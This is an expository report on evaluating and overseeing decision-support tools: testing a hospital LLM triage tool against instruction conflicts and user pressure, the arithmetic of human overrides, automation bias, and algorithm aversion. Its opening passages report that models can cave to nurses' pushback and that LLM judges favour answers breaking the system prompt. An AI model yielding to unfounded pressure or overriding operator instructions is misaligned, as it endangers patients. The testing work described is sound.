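A team can test with little effort whether a tool follows stated priorities. Using a few hundred old cases, the team raises the weight the prompt gives to missed cases in steps and checks that the number of urgent recommendations never falls. It then raises the weight given to false alarms and checks that the number never rises. The team should repeat both tests with several phrasings and compare the recommendations with the threshold implied by each ratio of the two weights. If the tool fails, the team can set the threshold in ordinary software instead of the prompt.

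To test conflicts between the operator and the user, the team needs two versions of each test. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) runs each task once with only the higher-priority instruction and once with a contradictory one added. If the triage model fails to mention missing test results in both versions, it can't follow the operator's instruction. If it fails to mention them only when the nurse asks for a short answer, it is following the nurse's request instead of the operator's higher-priority instruction. The benchmark also varies the language of the instructions, which would matter in a hospital where staff type in different languages.

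The test for pressure can use the first of the two *GenCtrl* bounds, but here a small reachable set is the desired result. The team holds a patient's notes fixed and sends the model 194 messages that contain doubt, insistence or a claim to be a consultant, but no new facts. If the recommended level never changes, the team can be very confident that no other level comes up in 5% or more of the responses to such messages. *MedPRESS* (2026) adds a useful measure for longer conversations, the turn at which the model first abandons its answer.

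A model could pass this test by ignoring the nurse. One prompt in *MedPRESS* instructs the model to disregard any comments, opinions or corrections from the user. This might reduce sycophancy, but it could also lead the model to ignore a report that a patient is taking blood thinners. The team therefore also needs matched cases in which the nurse supplies a real and relevant fact that should change the level, and a tool is acceptable only if it passes both tests.

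Scoring needs care too. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that language models judging such conflicts often rate the answer that obeys the user and breaks the system prompt higher, and that most of them did significantly worse than guessing on one set of examples. McCauley and colleagues got better results from a judge with a detailed scoring guide, which agreed with people on all 300 responses they checked. Software can read an urgency level without any judge, so the team needs people or a tested judge only for the rest of the answer.

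Even if the model never wrongly gives in to pressure during 300 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. In a department where nurses argue with the tool 200 times a day, that could mean two wrong concessions daily. The team also has to run the tests again if the vendor replaces the model.

If the model fails under pressure and instructions don't fix it, the hospital can change the tool's design. Yamin and colleagues obtained each probability in a separate query containing only the case. The triage tool could likewise calculate its estimate from the notes alone and recalculate it only when someone changes a recorded fact. The nurse could still discuss the estimate with the model, but the discussion could not change it. A nurse who wrote "probably just anxiety" in the notes would still influence the estimate, so the hospital would also have to decide which parts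 of the notes the model reads.

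## Whether people overrule at the right times

Even a tool that passes every steering test will be wrong about some patients, and those patients depend on someone overruling it. But people who can overrule the tool can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether overrides improve decisions depends on how often the tool is right, how often people correct its mistakes, and how often they overrule it when it is right.

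### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a system is right with probability a. Its user corrects a share r of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct answers. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

a − a × w + (1 − a) × r

Overrides raise accuracy only if the user gains more from corrections than they lose from spoiled answers, which means:

r / w > a / (1 − a)

A system that is right 90% of the time gives nine correct answers for every error, so overruling it improves accuracy only if the share of errors the user corrects (r) is more than nine times the share of correct answers they spoil (w). If the system is right 95% of the time, r has to be more than 19 times w. The table shows the results for a user who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers, over 1,000 cases with each of four systems.

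| Accuracy of the system | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy | r / w needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84% | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 20 | 47.5 | 92.25% | 19 |
| 99% | 4 | 49.5 | 94.45% | 99 |

This user's ratio is eight, so their overrides help if the system is right less than about 89% of the time. Above that, they do more harm as the system improves. Final accuracy still rises, however, so it isn't worth buying a worse system just to make the user's overrides more useful.

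The formula counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose the head CT tool is right 90% of the time, and the 40 errors that radiologists correct are 10 missed bleeds and 30 false alarms. The 45 correct answers that they wrongly overrule are all clear scans that they report as bleeding. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed bleed as nine, the corrections prevent 120 units and the wrong overrulings cause 45. Patients are better off overall, even though the final reports are less accurate than the tool.

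The formula also treats r and w as fixed, whereas people behave differently once they have learned to trust a system.

### Why people stop checking

Much of the early research on this concerned aviation. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid made errors of omission, missing events it failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong instructions when reliable instruments contradicted it. A radiologist using a decision support tool makes an error of omission by overlooking a bleed because the tool did not flag it, and an error of commission by reporting a harmless calcification as blood because the tool flagged it.

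People who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. Philosophers writing about machine learning have called this the control problem. Bainbridge pointed out that supervisors may also be unable to check the system in real time. Their skills fade without practice, so they become less able to take over. Their attention fades too. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it.

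People detect fewer failures in a reliable system than in an unreliable one. This isn't necessarily laziness. If checking a case takes three minutes, a person finds an error every half hour on average in a system that is right 90% of the time, but only every five hours in one that is right 99% of the time. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, cite work by Dell'Acqua in which people often put in less effort as their AI tools improved.

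Less vigilance does not always lead to more harm, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to catch. Suppose people catch 60% of the errors of a system that is right 90% of the time, but only 20% of the errors of one that is right 99% of the time. In 1,000 cases, they miss 40 errors with the first system and eight with the second. The danger is greatest when a system is accurate enough for people to trust it but still makes enough errors to cause significant harm.

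Some researchers have therefore suggested that a plainly imperfect tool can be safer than a fairly good one, because nobody relies on it blindly. Based on the table, users of the 80% system would have to correct 81% of its errors instead of 40%, without spoiling any more correct answers, to match the final accuracy reached with the 95% system.

Complacency also makes people overrule fewer correct answers. If the user in the table became half as likely to overrule the 95% system, whether it was right or wrong, final accuracy would rise from 92.25% to about 93.6%. Complacency is harmful only when people's overrides were improving accuracy overall.

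### Professionals who receive wrong advice

To measure r, researchers deliberately give professionals some wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of images that the radiologists rated correctly. The last column of the table combines the rates for the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 wrong ones.

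| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists improved on them, and only slightly. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the same rates would mean the very experienced radiologists were right only 79% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because radiologists can reasonably disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories. The review also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

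Experience made a similar difference in a study of brain aneurysms, although its nine readers were too few for precise estimates. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how they judged scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. So the older claim that automation misleads experts as much as novices looks too strong for these tasks.

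Advice can also mislead doctors who choose to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unmodified recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

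The group with the inserted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three flawed cases, it averaged about 28 points per flawed case. Every participant had received the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly did not stop flawed advice from lowering scores. No group worked without AI, so the trial also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

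One less alarming result comes from a trial of an AI model for lung pathology, in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 observations in which pathologists did harm by adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The lower figure is more useful for estimating the risk to a hospital's patients, and the higher one for judging how well its pathologists resist the model's errors.

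Many systems give a number instead of a yes or no, so people can follow them partly. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later. The AI's advice counted for nearly as much in the final estimates as the experts' own first judgement. It counted for more when they were short of time, but still slightly less than their own judgement.

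It makes sense for people to weight advice and their own estimate about equally if the advice is independent and roughly as good as their estimate. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but bad advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Gaube and others in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. A hospital that replaced its CT tool with a fallible colleague might therefore see some of the same errors.

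### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

The usual complaint about alerts is that clinicians ignore them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of drug safety alerts. Whether that is too many depends on how many of the alerts were correct. In the hospital comparison described earlier, only 16% of alerts from the bedside score NEWS2 were correct at the lowest threshold, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed 84% of them.

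Suppose two wards each receive 100 alerts, 16 of them true, and dismiss 84. One ward dismisses only the false alerts and acts on all 16 true ones. The other dismisses alerts at random and acts on two or three of the true ones. Both wards have the same override rate, so someone has to review the dismissed alerts to tell them apart. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed a sample of overridden medication alerts in outpatient care and judged only about half of the overrides appropriate.

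People who see frequent false alerts learn that dismissing an alert is usually right, while people who see a run of correct diagnoses from a system learn that accepting its diagnosis usually is. The same clinician can therefore dismiss too many alerts and still follow too many wrong diagnoses.

### When the other outcome is invisible

Field records show how people overrule systems under real pressure, but they usually include only the outcome of the choice the person made. When a judge detains a defendant whose risk score was low enough for release, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

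No one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but economists can estimate it for some of them when cases are assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and nine of them miss court or commit a crime. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 20 more, then about five of those 20 miss court or commit a crime, so about one in four of the strict judge's extra detentions prevented misconduct. This estimate fails if the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, and it doesn't cover defendants whom no judge would release.

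Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed tools for measuring overrides of a bail algorithm when outcomes are only partly visible. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrode no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which an average over all judges would have hidden.

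A randomised trial of another pretrial risk assessment gives less support to the algorithms. Showing a judge the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score would have made them less accurate. Whether courts should trust the score or the judge seems to depend on the particular score and judge.

A law can also have little lasting effect on judges' decisions. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for lower-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson compared the periods before and after and found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. Her comparison shows the effect of the whole policy, but it can't identify which overrides were mistakes.

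Judges may also follow advice without believing it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime.

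Employers have the same difficulty with missing outcomes, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that used a job test to sort applicants into green, yellow and red. They counted it as an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Green applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later also stayed longer than the yellow applicants hired as exceptions. Staying in a job is only one measure of a good hire, but managers with insight into applicants should have done better on it.

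People did much better in one case where a tool malfunctioned. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

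This method avoids the problem of missing outcomes by using the correct score as the standard. It shows that the workers noticed faulty scores, but it can't show that their decisions protected more children. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so, like the person who knows about the professor's broken leg, they had information with which to check the score. The bail judges and hiring managers may have relied more on impressions, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

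People who have information the system lacks may still overrule it at the wrong times if they combine the two badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. If a radiologist and the AI both rely on the same shadow on an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

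### People and AI together against either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis is largely about people overriding AI.

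Whether combining people with an AI helped depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either achieved alone.

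The override formula implies that people corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy with the birds, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers. With the hotel reviews, if they corrected 40% of its errors, they must have spoiled about 20% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, overrides are least useful where the AI outperforms an organisation's staff, which is also where the organisation has the most reason to buy it.

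Later work has qualified this conclusion without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its experiments from 2022–23. That result could have meant the problem was disappearing as AI or its interfaces improved.

The same team's new analysis makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small, so the exact figures may change.

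Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and participants did not find out which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on outcomes. Their results were slightly positive on average (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment varied feedback directly, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

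Experiments that give the person and the AI the same facts leave out the main reason to keep a person in charge, which is that the person may know something the AI doesn't. A radiologist may know that a patient received contrast dye in the last hour, for example, but a volunteer looking at bird pictures has no such extra information. These experiments therefore show how well people judge when to trust an AI, but they probably understate the value of a person who has information the AI lacks.

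Advice can also do harm even when nobody wrongly follows it. Ni and colleagues ran a large experiment at Alibaba, where customer service agents could adopt, modify or ignore an AI's drafts. The best agents provided worse service with the AI, although they used it less than others and were more sceptical of it. They spent more time away from each chat and answered more slowly, which suggests that the tool disrupted their work. The override formula can't capture this because it treats the quality of the rest of people's work as constant.

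### Remedies and their results

People are often advised to judge a case before they see the AI's advice, but this hasn't proved clearly better than showing the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

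People who make their own judgement first can still be misled by bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-ray images gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). At the overall rates, an AI that was right more than about 26% of the time would improve people's accuracy, so "better than people alone" is an easy standard to meet. Asking for a first judgement is still useful because it records what the person thought before the advice influenced them.

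Forcing people to reflect has had mixed results. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think for themselves before relying on an AI's suggestion, for instance by making them wait or ask for it. This reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did. But participants disliked the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

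In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to say that a figure was wrong, while others also had to supply the correct one. People who had to make this extra effort accepted more wrong figures. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitude towards AI was the best predictor of success, with sceptical people detecting more errors. An employer could select sceptical reviewers, but they might also overrule more correct answers when the system is very accurate.

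Warnings about uncertainty look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with inserted errors. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

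Part of the gain may come from the three extra opinions rather than from more careful thinking. Errors that researchers insert may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. If all four models tend to make the same mistake about a rare disease, the light will be green when the doctor most needs a warning. A hospital would have to test the light on errors the model made by itself.

Explanations have mostly helped less than hoped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the 2026 one. Berger and colleagues offer a possible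 reason for the disagreement. Experiments that combined explanations with feedback on outcomes had tentatively positive results (g = 0.3), while those with explanations alone had clearly negative ones (g = −0.31). Explanations may be of little use until people have learned when they accompany wrong answers.

Training people or telling them to be careful has a weak record. The physicians in Pakistan were vulnerable despite 20 hours of instruction. In a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes to AI before they read the images, but this made no significant difference. Practice with feedback may work better, but radiologists can learn from feedback only if the hospital finds out what happened to the patient and tells them.

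Public pressure doesn't seem to help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the judges followed the algorithm's advice more often without using it more effectively.

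Another approach is to have people make fewer of the decisions that the system also makes. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two alone. This finding is a correlation, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind. Researchers on the control problem also recommend dividing tasks this way, provided the system is extremely reliable at its part, because otherwise someone has to supervise that part and the problem returns.

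### Free, justified or restricted overrides

An organisation can let users override freely, require a written reason, or allow overrides only for certain kinds of facts. None of the experiments described here compares all three rules. The field studies of bail and hiring support restricting overrides, at least for people who have no special information. The child welfare case supports discretion, which workers there used well even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But *Bias in the Loop* suggests that extra work can discourage people from correcting errors, so requiring a written reason may stop good overrides along with bad ones.

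A hospital could settle the question for its own tool by randomly assigning the three rules to different weeks. For every scan, it would record the tool's output and the radiologist's final report. For a random sample, it would also record the radiologist's judgement before seeing the output. Specialists who had seen neither the flag nor the report would establish the correct answer, using later scans where possible. The hospital could then calculate r and w under each rule and compare the total harm from missed bleeds, false alarms and delays. In the weeks with restricted overrides, radiologists would still need to be able to correct any dangerous error at once, and the hospital would count each such correction as a failure of the rule.

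Requiring written reasons for overrides is worthwhile if the reasons help distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose radiologists who override the tool are right 80% of the time when they cite a specific fact, such as recent contrast dye, and 30% of the time when they cite a general impression. If wrongly overriding the tool is as bad as wrongly accepting its output, the hospital should keep allowing overrides based on specific facts and restrict those based on general impressions. If radiologists are right equally often in both cases, writing down reasons only takes up their time. The hospital should also check whether radiologists correct fewer of the tool's errors once they have to give reasons.

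It is hard to estimate r because errors are rare. A tool that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 errors in 1,000 scans. If radiologists correct 20 of them, the true value of r could be from about 28% to 54%. To narrow this range, hospitals could pool their results or insert old scans on which the tool was wrong. Inserting old scans provides data faster, but too many of them would make radiologists more suspicious than they are on an ordinary day.

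Courts can't run the same test, since no judge can ethically release defendants at random to see who offends. They could still look for judges like the 10% who beat the algorithm and give them more freedom to override it. But if a hundred judges override at random, several will appear to beat the algorithm by luck. A court would have to identify the good judges from one set of cases and confirm their record on another before relaxing the rule for them.

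## Whether adjustable recommendations give control or only the feeling of it

Adjustability is the freedom to change a recommendation before using it, either by any amount or within set limits. A bakery manager might bake 220 loaves when the software forecasts sales of 200, whereas a judge can only follow or reject a recommendation to detain someone. People use adjustable systems more and are happier with them. They may value having influence over the result, or adjusting may just make them comfortable with a result that would have been much the same anyway.

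### How little adjustment people need

Much of the research starts from algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if people make bigger ones. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had 288 people predict American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject, and earned more for closer forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

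Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model or only their own forecasts for all 20 students. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and 73% did when they could change only ten of the 20 forecasts, but by any amount. Both groups that could change forecasts made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model.

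A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. The differences between the three limits could easily be due to chance. On average, people changed the forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them by 5 percentiles with a limit of 10 and by 1.3 with a limit of 2.

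Being able to adjust a forecast by at most 2 percentiles gives people almost no influence over the result. Even someone who always moved the forecast in the right direction could have reduced the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. Participants who chose the model also gave up the right to enter any number outside that limit. About a fifth of the participants therefore gave up nearly all control over their forecasts because they were offered a very small amount of it.

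In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. For the first round, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned them to use a model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and having a limit made little difference to their satisfaction. Everyone then learned how far off the forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had already used it unchanged. Having some control in the first round seems to have made people more willing to give it up in the second. However, the people who had used the model unchanged had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not learned how large their own errors were.

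An employer therefore can't use satisfaction to measure how much control its staff have.

### Bicycle rentals

Bohlen and colleagues repeated the test with a different task and added a question about transparency. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, using the temperature, wind speed, humidity, weather, time and type of day. Average demand was 190 bikes. Participants learned that the model used the same six facts and was off by about 80 bikes on average.

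One group could either work alone or use the model's predictions unchanged. A second group could either work alone or use the model and change each prediction by up to 50 bikes. The third group had no initial choice to make, because everyone in it saw every prediction and could change it by any amount. About half the participants in each group also saw curves showing how each fact raised or lowered the model's prediction.

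| Permitted change | Participants | Chose the model | Mean error, logic shown | Mean error, logic hidden | Mean error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 51.1% | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Up to 50 bikes | 88 | 73.9% | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Any amount | 100 | No choice to make | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Both groups that could change the predictions did significantly better than the group that couldn't, but not significantly differently from each other. Showing the logic made no significant difference. People who saw it chose the model 63.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who didn't, and their errors were slightly smaller at every level of adjustability. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so showing the logic may have helped a little.

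A rough calculation suggests that the gain from adjustability came entirely from more people using the model. In the group that couldn't change anything, 47 people used the model and 45 worked alone, and the average error was 128.3 bikes. If the model really was off by 80 bikes in the experiment, the 45 must have been off by about 179 on average. If the people who worked alone in the second group did equally badly, and the 65 who chose the model left every prediction untouched, that group's average error would have been about 106. The actual figure was 109.5, so the adjustments seem to have made the predictions slightly worse.

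The third group's results are consistent with this. Their average error was 100, and it would have been about 80 if they had never changed a prediction. They still did well compared with the others, mainly because nobody in that group had to forecast without seeing the model. Their errors also varied much less from person to person.

Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that users can find and correct a model's shortcomings. They may be right, but luck could produce a similar number. Someone who made small random changes to 20 predictions would beat the model nearly half the time, and 165 participants could both see the predictions and change them. A second set of forecasts from the same people would show whether those who beat the model had any skill.

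### What the adjustments cost

Other evidence suggests that adjustability makes decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same maths test with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimates and another person's. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources were equally accurate and nearly always gave almost the same number. Some participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could change it freely.

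People who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose to use the model 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people who could adjust it. Being able to adjust the estimate also raised people's confidence in their predictions from 41 to 48 on a scale of 100, but their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. The increase in error is small, though probably not due to chance.

The participants changed 63% of the estimates, but they did not focus on the worst ones. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the better estimates, and their changes to the worst estimates were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". It is hard to see how they could have succeeded, since they received no feedback and had only the facts that the model had already used. A student who did far better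 than the profile suggested would have been as hard for them to predict as for the model.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones because the alternative to the model was different. In the bicycle experiment, people who rejected the model fell back on their own much worse forecasts, so every extra user reduced the average error. In the Swiss experiment, people who rejected the model got an equally good estimate from someone else, so greater use of the model did not reduce the error, while bad adjustments increased it.

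The two effects fit into one condition. Let u₀ be the share of people who use a system when they can't change its output, and u₁ the share who use it when they can. M is the system's average error, H is the error of people who don't use it, and c is the amount that users' changes add to the system's error. Adjustability reduces the average error if:

(u₁ − u₀) × (H − M) > u₁ × c

With the rough figures for the bicycle experiment, the left side is 0.228 × 99, or about 22.5 bikes, and the right side is 0.739 × 5, or about 3.7. The gain from extra use was about six times the loss from the changes. In the Swiss experiment H equals M, so the left side is zero. Whether c is positive depends on how often people correct errors and how often they make good answers worse, as in the override formula.

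The condition also shows why organisations should be careful about applying these experiments to their own staff. If a bank requires every loan officer to start from the software's score, u₀ and u₁ are both 1 and adjustability can't increase use. Adjustability then improves accuracy only if the officers' changes make the scores more accurate. In the first round of the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, where everyone had to use the model, people who could adjust it freely did worse than people who couldn't adjust it at all.

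Limiting how much people can adjust a model's forecasts reduces the accuracy lost through adjustment. In the second round of that experiment, people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. The comparison is imperfect because people chose among these methods. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either the limited version or the free one, and the groups offered the limited version did better overall.

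Limits do harm when the user has important information that the model lacks. Suppose a street festival will bring thousands of visitors to the city tomorrow. The bicycle model's six facts don't include the festival, and a planner who expects 300 extra rentals can add only 50. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may increase accuracy in such cases. As with overrides, an organisation could make an exception when the planner names a specific fact.

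### Control over how a model is made

People can also influence a model before it produces any recommendations. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish outcome control, the ability to appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, the ability to shape how the model is developed. A planner exercises outcome control by adding 50 bikes to a prediction, and process control by deciding which facts the model should use, which affects every later prediction.

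"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control" reports that people were more willing to use a model if they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not if they could change its inputs. Giving people both process control and outcome control (a say in how the model's predictions are used) reduced algorithm aversion no more than giving them just one. This result fits better with the idea that people want some say and are satisfied once they have it than with the idea that they want as much influence as possible.

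The evidence for outcome control is also less consistent than the bicycle study suggests. Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the later version of the paper, reports that a replication attempt on two online platforms only partly confirmed the earlier findings.

Most laypeople can't predict how choosing one training algorithm over another will change a forecast, so this kind of process control may give them mostly a feeling of control. Experienced staff can do more with it. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who choose between forecasting models are often good at avoiding the worst one, though they don't always pick the best. Letting them choose can also make them more satisfied and lead them to make fewer changes afterwards. The physician who edited the sepsis model had even stronger process control and could see what each edit did before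 saving it.

### Buttons marked "not interested"

In all these experiments, people who adjusted a prediction saw the number change, but social media users can rarely see what a control has done. Video recommendations matter much less than credit scores, but here too users decide whether to follow the advice, and researchers can test the controls on a large scale.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts. Each account first watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting until the researchers could see how the feed responded. They then copied each account with its viewing history. Over the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". In the last phase, some copies continued as before and others went back to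 watching the topic. The researchers ran the test five times for each topic.

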